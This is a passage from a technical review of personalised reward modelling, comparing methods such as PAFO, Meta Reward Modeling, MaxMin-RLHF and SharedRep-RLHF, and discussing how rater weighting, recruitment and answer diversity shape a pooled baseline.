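Information about individuals can also come from what they write about their needs. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different person and each with a rubric listing the points that person wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and one that deliberately avoided it. Human evaluators gave the first kind at least 4.8 out of 5 for meeting the rubric and the second kind about 1.5. Both kinds scored above 4 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, though the first kind scored somewhat higher.

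The best reward model tested, given no information about the person, picked the answer that followed the rubric 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues explain that personal wishes partly overlap with general good sense. For one question about a problem at work, the rubric called for advice on talking to a supervisor, which most people would consider sensible anyway. When the prompt included the rubric, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 98% to 99% of the time.

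A person's history was much less useful than the rubric. Including up to ten of their earlier posts in the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues trained another model to infer a rubric from the history, which recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level reached without any history. They also trained five kinds of reward model with and without a summary of the person's history. The summary helped in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter language model, but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one.

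Past choices can be even harder for a language model to use. When Barreto and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten choices by a simulated rater, both models predicted that rater's other choices no better than chance.

The 98% measures something different from the accuracies on PRISM, because in Personalized RewardBench the rubric determined which of the two answers counted as preferred, not the person who asked the question. The model that scored 98% had also written both answers. The result shows that a list of wishes is enough to identify an answer written to satisfy it, but it doesn't show that such a list would predict the person's actual choices equally well.

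A rubric also describes what one person wants from the answer to one question, whereas Reward Basis Decomposition tries to estimate a taste that stays the same across all of a person's questions. If people differ mainly in what they need from particular answers, a rubric could be very informative while a fixed personal direction adds almost nothing.

### Why results on people and simulations differ

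Simulated raters leave more for a personalised model to gain. Suppose a rater's lasting taste conflicts with the pooled model's prediction on a fraction d of pairs, and the rater chooses in line with that taste with probability c. A perfect personal model would be right with probability c. The pooled model would be right with probability

(1 − d)c + d(1 − c) = c − d(2c − 1)

Personalisation can therefore add at most d(2c − 1). If d is 20%, the maximum gain is 20 percentage points for a rater who always follows their taste (c = 1), 10 points for one who follows it 75% of the time, and 4 points for one who follows it 60% of the time. A real model would gain less, because it has to estimate the rater's taste from a limited number of equally unreliable choices.

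Dong and colleagues similarly argue that the room for personalisation lies between the pooled model's accuracy and the rater's own consistency. Their data suggests that counting disagreements is not enough to measure it. On 27% of Reddit comparisons, at least 30% of raters disagreed with the majority. The figure for PersonalLLM was only 16%, yet personalisation helped far more there. PersonalLLM's simulated raters are perfectly consistent, so all their disagreement reflects taste, whereas some of the Reddit raters' disagreement must be error or indifference. Separating the two would require the same people to judge the same pairs more than once, and Dong and colleagues had no such repeated judgements for Reddit.

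The form of the preferences also matters, because the raters in PersonalLLM and in the positive controls have preferences of the kind that LoRe and Reward Basis Decomposition assume.

Raters in PRISM also wrote their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues point out that people with different preferences tend to write different prompts, so a model trained on pooled choices can learn which answers suit people who ask a certain kind of question. The shared part may therefore already capture some differences between raters, leaving less for an individual deviation to explain. Simulated raters usually judge answers to prompts drawn from a common pool, so the prompts carry no information about the rater.

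That may help explain a result from Kirk and colleagues' follow-up study of PRISM raters. The raters talked to one language model fine-tuned with P-RLHF on their individual choices and another fine-tuned on everyone's pooled choices, without knowing which was which. They preferred both to the original model, but the individual version did only slightly better than the pooled one.

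## What happens to raters with rare preferences

A reward model's average accuracy can rise while its predictions for raters with unusual preferences get worse. If these raters make up 15% of the total, a gain of one percentage point for everyone else outweighs a loss of up to about 5.7 points for them. Developers who compare models only by average accuracy won't notice this loss.

### Why common preferences dominate training

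In Bradley–Terry training, each choice pushes up the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one. The strength of the push is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that choice. In the earlier example of 70 raters who always want detail and 30 who never do, the pooled model settled on a 70% chance for the detailed answer, so each minority choice pushes with a strength of 0.7 and each majority choice with 0.3. The totals, 30 × 0.7 and 70 × 0.3, are equal and cancel out, so training leaves the model favouring detail.

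Minority raters may also disagree with one another, in which case their effects on training partly cancel while the majority's add up. *PAFO* (Pareto Fairness Optimization) attributes minority raters' disadvantage both to common preferences supplying more training signal and to that signal being more consistent.

Even when each rater has individual weights, all the raters' choices together train the baseline and the shared directions, so the majority has the most influence on both.

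### The gap between simulated groups

PAFO's developers measured the problem on two sets of simulated raters. They created one set from PersonalLLM, with 100 raters who each had 20 training choices and 20 test choices. They calculated each rater's support rate, the average share of the other raters who would make the same choices, and defined the minority as the 15 raters with the lowest support rates.

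Their second dataset, DSP, has five answers to each prompt. Four are in the styles of academia, business, entertainment and literature, and the fifth has no special style. Of the 500 simulated raters, 60% always prefer academic answers, 25% always prefer business answers, and 5% always prefer each of the other three kinds. The raters in these last three groups form the minority. Each pair contains an answer of the rater's favourite kind and an answer of one of the other four kinds, picked at random.

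| Reward model | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational Preference Learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF with a fairness penalty | 71.3% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 79.0% |
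| P-RLHF with extra weight on the minority | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The pooled model did worse than guessing for DSP's minority raters. A model that had learned only to rank academic answers first and business answers second would be wrong whenever a minority rater's favourite was paired with either, which happens in half the pairs. In the other half, the favourite is paired with another minority kind, and any fixed ranking is right half the time when averaged over the three minority groups. Such a model would therefore be 25% accurate for the minority, not far below the pooled model's 31.5%.

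Two of the personalised methods didn't help. Variational Preference Learning did slightly worse than the pooled model for all four groups, perhaps because of posterior collapse. Group Preference Optimization, which uses a separate network to process a rater's past choices, raised accuracy for PersonalLLM's majority by 0.9 points but lowered it for the minority by 22.7. P-RLHF, which uses individual offsets, did far better. PAFO builds on P-RLHF, which accounts for 13.7 points of PAFO's 18.3-point lead over the pooled model for PersonalLLM's minority and 38.2 points of its 43.0-point lead on DSP.

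The DSP results also show that choosing a method by its average accuracy can hurt minority raters. Overall accuracy was 77.5% with the fairness penalty and 75.8% with extra weight on the minority. A developer going by the average would choose the penalty, and accuracy for minority raters would be 3.6 points lower.

### Specialists and distillation

PAFO trains a separate specialist for each group, then combines the specialists into one model:

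1. Train a P-RLHF model on everyone's choices, with some of each rater's past choices in the prompt. The majority dominates this model, so it serves as the majority's specialist.
2. Copy it and continue training each copy on one minority group's choices.
3. Start a final model, called the student, from one of the minority specialists.
4. Train the student on all the choices. For each pair, it learns both from the rater's choice and from the probability that the specialist for the rater's group gives to that choice.

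Learning from another model's probabilities is called distillation. The training loss is

α × (Bradley–Terry loss) + (1 − α) × (distillation loss)

If the specialist gives the rater's choice a probability of 90% and the student gives it 60%, distillation pushes the student with a strength of 0.3. The push disappears once the two probabilities match, so it is strongest for the groups where the student lags furthest behind its specialist.

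The minority specialist for PersonalLLM predicted 86.7% of the minority's choices, but its accuracy for the majority fell to 74.5%. On DSP, the figures were 82.7% and 49.4%. For the minority, the combined model kept only 29% of the specialist's gain over P-RLHF on PersonalLLM and 37% on DSP. Distilling the majority's specialist for everyone gave the minority almost no gain, so the separate specialists do contribute.

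PAFO aims for a Pareto improvement, a change that helps at least one group and hurts none. Compared with P-RLHF, it raised accuracy for both groups on both datasets. But on DSP, its accuracy for the majority was 0.04 points below the pooled model's and 0.26 points below the fairness penalty's, so it isn't strictly a Pareto improvement over those two methods. The 0.04-point difference is trivial, about three choices in 8,500. The majority figure also combines academic and business raters, so accuracy could have fallen for one of them even where the combined figure rose. PAFO's theoretical argument doesn't rule out losses either, because it assumes that a specialist always gives the rater's choice at least as high a probability as the student does, and the training doesn't enforce this.

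Simple reweighting did almost as well as PAFO. On PersonalLLM, multiplying the minority's loss by at most 1.3 also improved on P-RLHF for both groups, and PAFO beat reweighting for the minority by 5 test choices out of 300. As Bose and colleagues explain, each PersonalLLM rater at this diversity setting aligns closely with one of ten reward models. The 15 minority raters may therefore be near-copies of one or two models. PAFO's advantage is clearer on DSP, where reweighting lowered the majority's score by 2 points.

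PAFO needs group labels in training, though not when it scores answers for a rater. The support rate is easy to calculate for simulated raters, because the experimenter can compute how each would judge any pair. With people, many raters would have to judge the same pairs. PRISM's raters did not do this, since they wrote their own prompts.

PAFO narrowed the accuracy gap. On PersonalLLM, a support rate 10 points higher was associated with accuracy 7.7 points higher under the pooled model, 5.2 points higher under P-RLHF and 4.2 points higher under PAFO.

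### The worst-served raters on PRISM

Meta Reward Modeling, the method with a learned starting point, needs no groups. Cai and colleagues give more weight in training to raters whose choices the model still predicts badly after adapting to them. If a rater's loss is L, the weight is

σ((L − τ)/γ)

where τ is a threshold set so that a chosen fraction of the raters in each training batch lie above it, and γ controls how sharply the weight changes around it. In the main experiments each batch has two raters, the fraction is one half and γ is 0.5. If the threshold lies midway between the two losses and they differ by 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

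A high loss can come from inconsistent choices rather than unusual taste, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. Their formula also adds up the loss over a rater's choices, which favours people who made more of them. A rater with 12 choices and an average loss of 0.6 would get a weight of 0.92, while one with 6 choices and a higher average of 0.8 would get 0.08.

Cai and colleagues report the average accuracy for the worst-served 10%, 20% and 50% of raters. The first three rows below are their PRISM results for raters in the training data. The last two rows show what chance alone would produce if the model were equally good for everyone.

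| | All raters | Worst 10% | Worst 20% | Worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.8% | 37.9% | 43.4% | 52.8% |
| Without extra weight on hard raters | 64.5% | 37.5% | 43.0% | 52.5% |
| Without the learned starting point | 63.1% | 35.9% | 41.8% | 51.2% |
| Chance, 10 test choices each | 65% | 37% | 44% | 53% |
| Chance, 15 test choices each | 65% | 43% | 48% | 55% |

The chance rows assume that the model has a 65% probability of correctly predicting any choice by any rater, independently of the others. With 10 test choices per rater, the model would by chance predict four or fewer correctly for about 9% of raters. Ranking raters by their test results puts these unlucky raters at the bottom, and the same results are then used to measure how badly the model treats them.

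Ten to fifteen test choices per rater is plausible. Cai and colleagues held out half of each rater's data, and the median PRISM rater made 19 choices. Eldagla and colleagues split the dataset differently and had a median of 15 test pairs per rater. Unequal numbers of test choices and correlations between pairs from the same conversation would each lower the chance figures further.

If all raters were equally easy to predict and each had 10 test choices, chance alone would reproduce all three of the worst-rater figures to within a point. The sharp drop, which Cai and colleagues found with every method, is therefore weak evidence for their interpretation that existing methods fail people with atypical preferences. With 15 choices each, the reported accuracy for the worst tenth would be about 5 points below what chance predicts, so some of the differences between raters could be real. This could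 be tested by choosing the worst-served raters on one half of their test choices and measuring accuracy on the other half. If only luck separated the raters, accuracy for the chosen group would be about 65% on the second half.

There is little sign that putting extra weight on hard raters helps them in particular. It raised accuracy for the worst tenth by 0.4 points, with a standard deviation of 1.3 across random splits. Overall accuracy rose by 0.3 points, and a uniform improvement of that size would lift the worst tenth by about as much. For new raters, the worst tenth gained 0.7 points and the average rose by 0.4. Concentrating on the hardest 10% in each batch instead of the hardest half made results worse, even for the worst-served raters. The learned starting point raised accuracy for the worst tenth by 2.0 points, slightly more than it did for raters overall.

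PAFO's comparison avoids this selection problem, because it picks out the minority by support rate and not by the model's test results.

### Maximising the lowest reward

An older remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, proposed by Chakraborty and colleagues in 2024, changes how the language model is trained. It fits a separate reward model to each group, then trains the language model to maximise the average reward of whichever group has the lowest. Suppose one language model would give the majority an average reward of 8 and the minority 2, and another would give them 6 and 5. If the majority makes up 80% of raters, the first has the higher overall average, 6.8 against 5.8. The second is better by MaxMin-RLHF's objective, because its lowest group average is 5 rather than 2.

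The method compares rewards between groups, but Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point, so shifting one group's scores could change which group appears worst off. Developers therefore need another way to put the groups' scores on a common scale.

A small group also supplies too little data for a reliable reward model of its own. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated one of MaxMin-RLHF's experiments with smaller and smaller minorities, and found that the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results approached the majority's. Trying to protect the worst-off group helps little if the reward model is inaccurate about what that group wants.

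Their alternative still aims to maximise the lowest reward but learns the groups' reward models together. As in LoRe, each group's direction is a weighted average of shared directions, so the majority's choices help the model learn whatever the groups have in common. Mukherjee and colleagues derive error bounds for both approaches. A group's bound shrinks with the square root of its own number of choices when the models are separate, but with the square root of the total number of choices when they share directions. For a group that supplies 1% of the data, these rates differ by a factor of ten.

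The second bound is too optimistic for very small groups. Taken literally, it would apply even to a group that had made no choices, whose weights the data could not determine. Sharing reduces the number of choices a group needs to make, but the group must still make enough to determine its weights.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on simulated groups. In a task based on film reviews, the majority wanted concise text, while the minority wanted text that was positive and, to a lesser extent, concise. In a maths task, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%, but the majority otherwise wanted brevity and the minority wanted step-by-step Socratic explanations. The table shows the minority's average score for the language model's answers.

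| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training with the true rewards gave 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. On reviews, where both groups want conciseness, sharing did better than separate models at every minority size. On maths, it did better up to 10% but worse at 15% and 20%. This is probably because the two groups want nearly opposite things there, so the majority's data both helps and harms, and separate models work better once the minority has enough data. The exact crossover point is uncertain because MaxMin-RLHF's maths scores rise and fall irregularly.

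The gains in the experiments must come from training the groups' models together, not from limiting the number of directions. There were two groups, and the experiments used 2 directions for reviews and 16 for maths, so each group could have had its own direction and the limit didn't restrict what the models could represent.

### Training on disagreements

A developer could also skip the choices that a general model already predicts and train only on the rest. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, did this for PRISM raters from seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They treated American and British raters as the majority and left them out. For each country, they started from an existing "global" reward model and applied two steps:

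1. The filter keeps a pair only if the global model gives the rater's choice a probability below a threshold. At 50%, only disagreements remain.
2. The weighting multiplies the loss on each pair by exp((r(chosen) − r(rejected))/β), capped at 1, where r is the global model's score. With β = 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.37 if the global model scores the rejected answer 1 higher, and 0.05 if it scores it 3 higher.

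The results below are averages over the seven countries, with a small OpenAssistant reward model as the global model. The last column covers only the test choices that contradict the global model.

| Training | All test choices | Choices that contradict the global model |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0%, by definition |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
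| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filter and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The filter keeps label noise and concentrates it. Suppose a rater's real preference differs from the global model's on 20% of pairs, and the rater chooses wrongly at random 20% of the time. Genuine disagreements that the rater reports correctly make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of all pairs. Mistaken choices on pairs where the rater agrees with the global model make up 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. The filter keeps both, so half of the remaining labels are wrong, compared with 20% before filtering. It also keeps pairs that the global model misjudged, where raters from any country might have made the same choice.

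Training on the filtered pairs alone gave poor results, but label noise may not be the cause. Every label in such a dataset contradicts the global model, so even with perfect labels, a reward model could learn to reverse the global model indiscriminately. The figures suggest that this happened. The filter-only model contradicted the global model on 63% of the choices where people had done so and on about 64% (calculated from the country results) of the choices where people had agreed with it. The model trained with both filtering and weighting contradicted it on 41% and about 22% of these choices respectively, so it could distinguish the two kinds to some extent.

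Oh and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreements may be raters' errors. They justify the weighting partly by arguing that a choice is more likely to be a mistake the more strongly the global model predicts the opposite choice. That is reasonable when mistakes are common, but the weighting also discounts the strongest real differences. Efron and Morris's cap on shrinkage protects people whose estimates are far from the average, whereas this weighting reduces how much is learned from a choice the further it is from the global model's prediction.

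A control experiment shows that the filter selects useful pairs. With a looser threshold that kept 58% of the data, training on the filtered pairs gave 63.7% accuracy, compared with 60.3% for random subsets of the same size with the same weighting. But these pairs could be useful because they reflect the country's tastes or because they correct the global model's mistakes. The results with a stronger global model, Tülu 3, are more consistent with the second explanation. It predicted 62.6% of choices without further training, 62.9% after training on all of a country's pairs and 61.8% after tuned filtering and weighting. Oh and colleagues suggest instead that the larger model overfits when it has fewer pairs.

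Country is also a crude stand-in for minority status, which this account defines by rare preferences. Grouping raters by country counts a Chilean with common preferences as part of a minority but leaves out an American with rare ones. National averages can hide minorities within a country, as Oh and colleagues themselves warn.

### A weaker pull or more data

Most of these remedies let rare preferences move the model further, and in doing so they also make it more sensitive to noise. The simple shrinkage formula shows the exchange. With shrinkage weight w, error variance V and distance D from the mean, one rater's expected squared error is w²V + (1 − w)²D². The best weight for that particular rater is

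w = D²/(D² + V)

When V = 4, the best weight is 0.69 for a rater 3 units from the mean and 0 for a rater exactly at the mean. If tastes have a variance of 1, a weight of 0.2 minimises the average error. The table shows the expected squared error for both raters at several weights. Reducing V from 4 to 1 takes about four times as many choices.

| Weight on own estimate | V = 4, at the mean | V = 4, 3 units away | V = 1, at the mean | V = 1, 3 units away |
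|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 5.92 | 0.04 | 5.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.25 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 0.8 | 2.56 | 2.92 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

With few choices, raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.8 halves the unusual rater's error and multiplies the typical rater's by 16. With four times as many choices, a weight of 0.8 gives both raters less error than a weight of 0.5 did with few choices. But more data barely helps the unusual rater if the weight stays at 0.2, because nearly all of that rater's error comes from the pull toward the mean. To reduce it, the designer has to weaken the pull as data accumulates.

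Noise is a problem with human data. Eldagla and colleagues' predictions for new raters got worse when they fitted deviations from the shared baseline to only a handful of choices. A weaker pull toward the baseline would probably have made the predictions even worse.

Pulling minority raters toward their own group's average avoids some of the conflict, because it reduces noise without pulling them toward the majority. PAFO's specialists do something similar, but the developer has to know the groups, and each group needs enough members to learn from.

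Raters might not need to make many more choices if the choices were more informative. Cai and colleagues suggest having models ask people questions that resolve ambiguity about their preferences, instead of relying on choices they have already made. It would be useful to ask about pairs of answers that the baseline and a plausible minority taste would rank differently, because a choice between two answers that everyone ranks the same way doesn't help show whether a rater is unusual.

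## How the choice and weighting of raters set the baseline

A fitted average depends on what its raters prefer, how much weight the training loss gives each rater, and which answers they are offered, since those answers limit what we can learn from their choices.

### Weighting by choice or by rater

Reward Basis Decomposition gives every choice equal weight in its training loss, while LoRe's published objective gives every rater equal weight.

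Suppose 90 raters make 10 choices each and 10 raters make 200 each. The ten busy raters supply 2,000 of the 2,900 choices, so they have 69% of the weight in the first loss but 10% in the second.

Now suppose the ninety always want detailed answers and the ten always want concise ones. If individual deviations stay near zero, the fit is almost pooled. With equal weight per choice, the detailed answer's lead is log(900/2,000), about −0.8, and the baseline predicts a 31% chance that a new rater will choose it. With equal weight per rater, the lead is log(90/10), about 2.2, and the predicted chance is 90%, so changing the weighting reverses which answer the baseline favours.

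Neither weighting is always better. A standard measure of a weighted sample is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, which gives the equivalent number of equally weighted raters or choices. Weighting by choice makes these 100 raters equivalent to about 21. Weighting by rater keeps all 100, but gives each choice by a busy rater a twentieth of the weight of anyone else's. If everyone had the same taste and only their individual choices were noisy, weighting by rater would make the 2,900 choices equivalent to about 1,100.

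The shrinkage formula suggests, as a compromise, weighting each rater's own estimate by 1/(T + V), where T is the variance of tastes across raters and V is the error variance of that estimate. Raters then count about equally when T is much larger than V, and roughly in proportion to the number of choices they made when V is much larger than T.

The weighting matters more in datasets where some raters contribute many more conversations than others. PRISM asked everyone for six conversations, while Community Alignment let people do as many as they liked. Zhang and colleagues report that raters in Community Alignment did a median of 26 conversations and a maximum of 249.

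Researchers also exclude raters with little data, which gives those raters zero weight under either loss. Bose and colleagues dropped PRISM raters with fewer than six conversations, leaving 1,286 of the 1,500. Eldagla and colleagues required at least 50 pairs per rater on Community Alignment for their main experiment and 100 for some others.

### A weak preference becomes a fixed choice

If 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, a pooled reward model gives A only a small lead. But a system that always returns the highest-scoring answer will return A every time.

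In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the single reward model with a small set of them. The share of models that score one answer above another should match the share of raters who prefer it, so if 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, three models out of five should score A higher. They prove that the number of models needed for an average squared error of ε is at most proportional to 1/ε, however many raters there are.

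The method doesn't require records of who made each choice, and it can't recover that information. Infinitely many mixtures of individual tastes produce the same percentages, so the set of models reflects how divided people are but doesn't show which views go together in one person. The developer still has to decide which model should serve each user.

### How the majority's favourite can lose

With only two answers, the baseline ranks the majority's preferred answer first, but with three or more it may not. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity in a pooled model. They prove that pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it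 beats the others.

The reason is that, at the best fit, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

Σ_b σ(u(a) − u(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b)

Here u is the fitted score, p(a, b) is the share of choices in which a beats b, and each answer's comparison with itself counts as half a win. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of u(a) for every answer, so the answer with more wins must have the higher score. A ridge penalty on the scores adds another increasing term, so it leaves the ranking unchanged.

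Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A is the majority's favourite and beats each of the others 60% to 40%, so its average share of wins is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. C averages 20%. B wins the Borda count, so the pooled model gives it the highest score.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first answer | Pooled model's prediction |
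|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

Even with unlimited data, the model is wrong about whether most people would choose A or B. That isn't necessarily bad, since B is everyone's first or second choice while 40% of raters put A last. But it means a baseline fitted to everyone's choices may not represent the majority.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count may also give raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

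Choices also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot is trained to mention the grants less. The majority gains a little convenience, but poorer students may miss information they need to afford college. No method that uses only anonymous choices can always rank responses correctly by their average benefit.

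Their theorem assumes that developers sample all pairs equally often, have unlimited data and can give each answer any score. Real reward models don't meet these conditions. In PRISM, most prompts come from a single rater, and the population direction in Reward Basis Decomposition must score every answer with the same 4,096 weights. The theorem therefore shows what pooling tends to do, but doesn't predict the exact ranking a real model will produce.

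### Answers that change the ranking of others

An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers it is compared with. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that this dependence remains even with infinite data. They study direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model, but note that similar results hold for reward models.

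In the example above, suppose the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently, with A and B equally common. Although C is nobody's favourite, its frequency determines which of the other two wins. B comes first only if C makes up more than 20% of the draws, and A comes first below that.

In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally common types of rater judge three answers, and raising the third answer's share from 2% to 4% is enough to reverse the ranking of the other two. In another example, one type of rater strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries rank first, although long and short ones both have a higher average reward.

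Shirali and colleagues use pairs of choices by the same person to estimate how much rewards vary between people, then partly correct for that variation. A personalised reward model also has data on who made each choice, so with enough data it could average people's individual scores instead of pooling their choices. But when a strong penalty holds individual deviations from the shared baseline near zero, as in the tuned version of Reward Basis Decomposition, the result is close to an ordinary pooled fit.

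### Another sample and another dataset

Eldagla and colleagues tested how much the population direction depends on which people are in the sample. They randomly split the 941 Community Alignment raters who had at least 100 pairs in English into two halves and fitted a direction to each. The scores from the two directions correlated at 0.92 on held-out pairs. The first half's direction predicted 67.0% of the second half's choices, compared with 67.2% for the second half's own direction.

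The directions were less alike, with a cosine of 0.37. This is possible because many different sets of weights give similar scores to the answers that people see. The two baselines would be nearly interchangeable on answers like those in Community Alignment, but their scores could differ more on unfamiliar ones.

The agreement may also be partly due to overlap between the halves. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the same candidate answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so some texts probably appeared in both halves.

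Changing the dataset made much more difference. Scores from the direction fitted to PRISM had a correlation of 0.61 with scores from the direction fitted to Community Alignment. The table shows how well each direction predicted held-out choices by 200 Community Alignment raters.

| Source of the scores | Accuracy on Community Alignment |
|---|---|
| Direction fitted to Community Alignment | 70.5% |
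| Pretrained reward head | 63.6% |
| Direction fitted to PRISM | 59.8% |

A developer would have served these raters better by using the pretrained model unchanged than by fitting a baseline to PRISM. The figures come from a single split, but the 3.8-point gap is about 340 of the 9,010 test pairs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The two groups of raters may have different values, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, some much better than others, while a single model wrote all the answers in Community Alignment. A direction fitted to PRISM may detect the marks of a weak model, which would be little use when every answer comes from the same model. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could ask one group of raters to judge answers from both datasets.

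### Recruitment and language

Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's raters through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They matched their British and American samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries to balance the sample across world regions. They acknowledge that the two large samples tilt the dataset toward countries that AI research already overrepresents. Fitting one baseline to all the raters carries that tilt into the reward model's scores.

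They also tested how much the choice of raters matters by repeatedly drawing a group of American raters, using the group's average ratings to select one of the 21 language models, and measuring how well that model suited other Americans. Smaller groups were more likely to select a poor model. Groups of 100 men generally made worse selections for the whole population than representative groups of 100.

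Groups of 100 white raters selected better language models for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but worse ones for non-white people. A developer who checked only the average would have preferred the all-white groups. The experiment tested the selection of a language model rather than the fitting of a reward model, but a fitted baseline could hide the same kind of loss.

For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues hired people through a data-labelling company at $28 to $90 an hour. They wanted each country's raters to resemble its users of generative AI, but the sample was far from that target. In India, 69% of raters were men. People over 55 struggled with the software, and some needed help by video call. A second round of recruitment targeted underrepresented groups, and the team also identified a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

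All the instructions were in English, and the company screened applicants for some knowledge of English, including those who would judge answers in Hindi or Portuguese. Zhang and colleagues warn that the data may not represent places where people don't speak English at all.

Eldagla and colleagues then kept only the English part of the dataset, discarding about two-thirds of the comparisons. Raters in France, Italy and Brazil worked in their own languages, so the filter presumably removed nearly all of them. Because of this filter and the minimum number of pairs, the population direction mostly describes Americans and English-speaking Indians who rated many pairs.

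The loss may be smaller than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues separately surveyed 15,000 people and measured values on two broad scales, from traditional to secular and from security to self-expression. Preferences varied widely within each of the five countries, but the overall pattern was similar across them. The survey used everyday requests, such as travel recommendations, so countries could still differ on politics or religion. They could also differ in the style of answer people like.

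### The answers people could choose from

Even a perfectly representative group of raters can express only the preferences that the answers they are shown allow. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer the everyday prompts from their survey in English. The answers nearly always favoured secular values and self-expression, and they matched the values of only 41% of people. When four answers were sampled in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases. This rose to 60% with the prompt for diverse answers that the researchers later used for Community Alignment.

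They then tested what a language model could learn from each kind of answer. They used PRISM's prompts with three sets of candidate answers, and replaced the human raters with GPT-4o, which always picked the answer closest to a chosen value and broke ties arbitrarily. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on these choices with direct preference optimisation, and GPT-4o judged how often the trained model expressed the value better than the original. A score of 50% means no improvement.

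| Value that GPT-4o favoured | Usual sampling from one model | PRISM's own answers | Diverse answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Security | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The rule for choosing was the same in every column, so the differences come from the answers. With PRISM's own answers, even a rater who applied one value to every choice would have taught the reward model little about that value. This is partly because the 21 models that wrote the answers tend to express similar values. PRISM also limited answers to about 50 words, which left them less room to differ. After the first turn, raters compared two answers from the model they had just rated highest, and Kirk and colleagues found that these were more alike and received closer scores.

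The experiment trained a language model, but a fitted baseline has the same limitation. If the two answers in each pair never differ in how traditional they are, the raters' choices contain no information about their preference for that quality. In Reward Basis Decomposition, the ridge penalty then sets the corresponding part of the population direction to zero, so the baseline would treat traditional and secular answers alike, however strongly the raters felt about them.

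Community Alignment offers a wider choice of answers, but it isn't neutral either. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the answers, and the instruction to "represent diverse values" didn't specify which ones, so the values included depended on the model. The researchers' prompts also avoided politics, health and human rights, although raters could raise such subjects in their own. Adding answers with rarer values lets more people express what they want, but under Borda count it can also change how the baseline ranks the common answers, just as the frequency of C determined whether A or B came first.

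## What the pretrained model contributes to the baseline

A fitted average also depends on the model that turns answers into numbers. Eldagla and colleagues fit their population direction to embeddings from a frozen reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. Meta first trained the underlying language model, Llama 3.1, to predict text and follow instructions. Skywork then trained it on choices between answers to make it a reward model. Either stage could have left preferences in the embeddings and in the pretrained reward head.

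### Love and freedom

To find out what reward models favour, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a piece of one, and there are about 128,000 in Llama 3's vocabulary and 256,000 in that of Gemma 2, Google's open model. The same developer had trained two of the reward models on the same preference data. The highest-scoring token was "LOVE" for the one built on Gemma and "freedom" for the one built on Llama.

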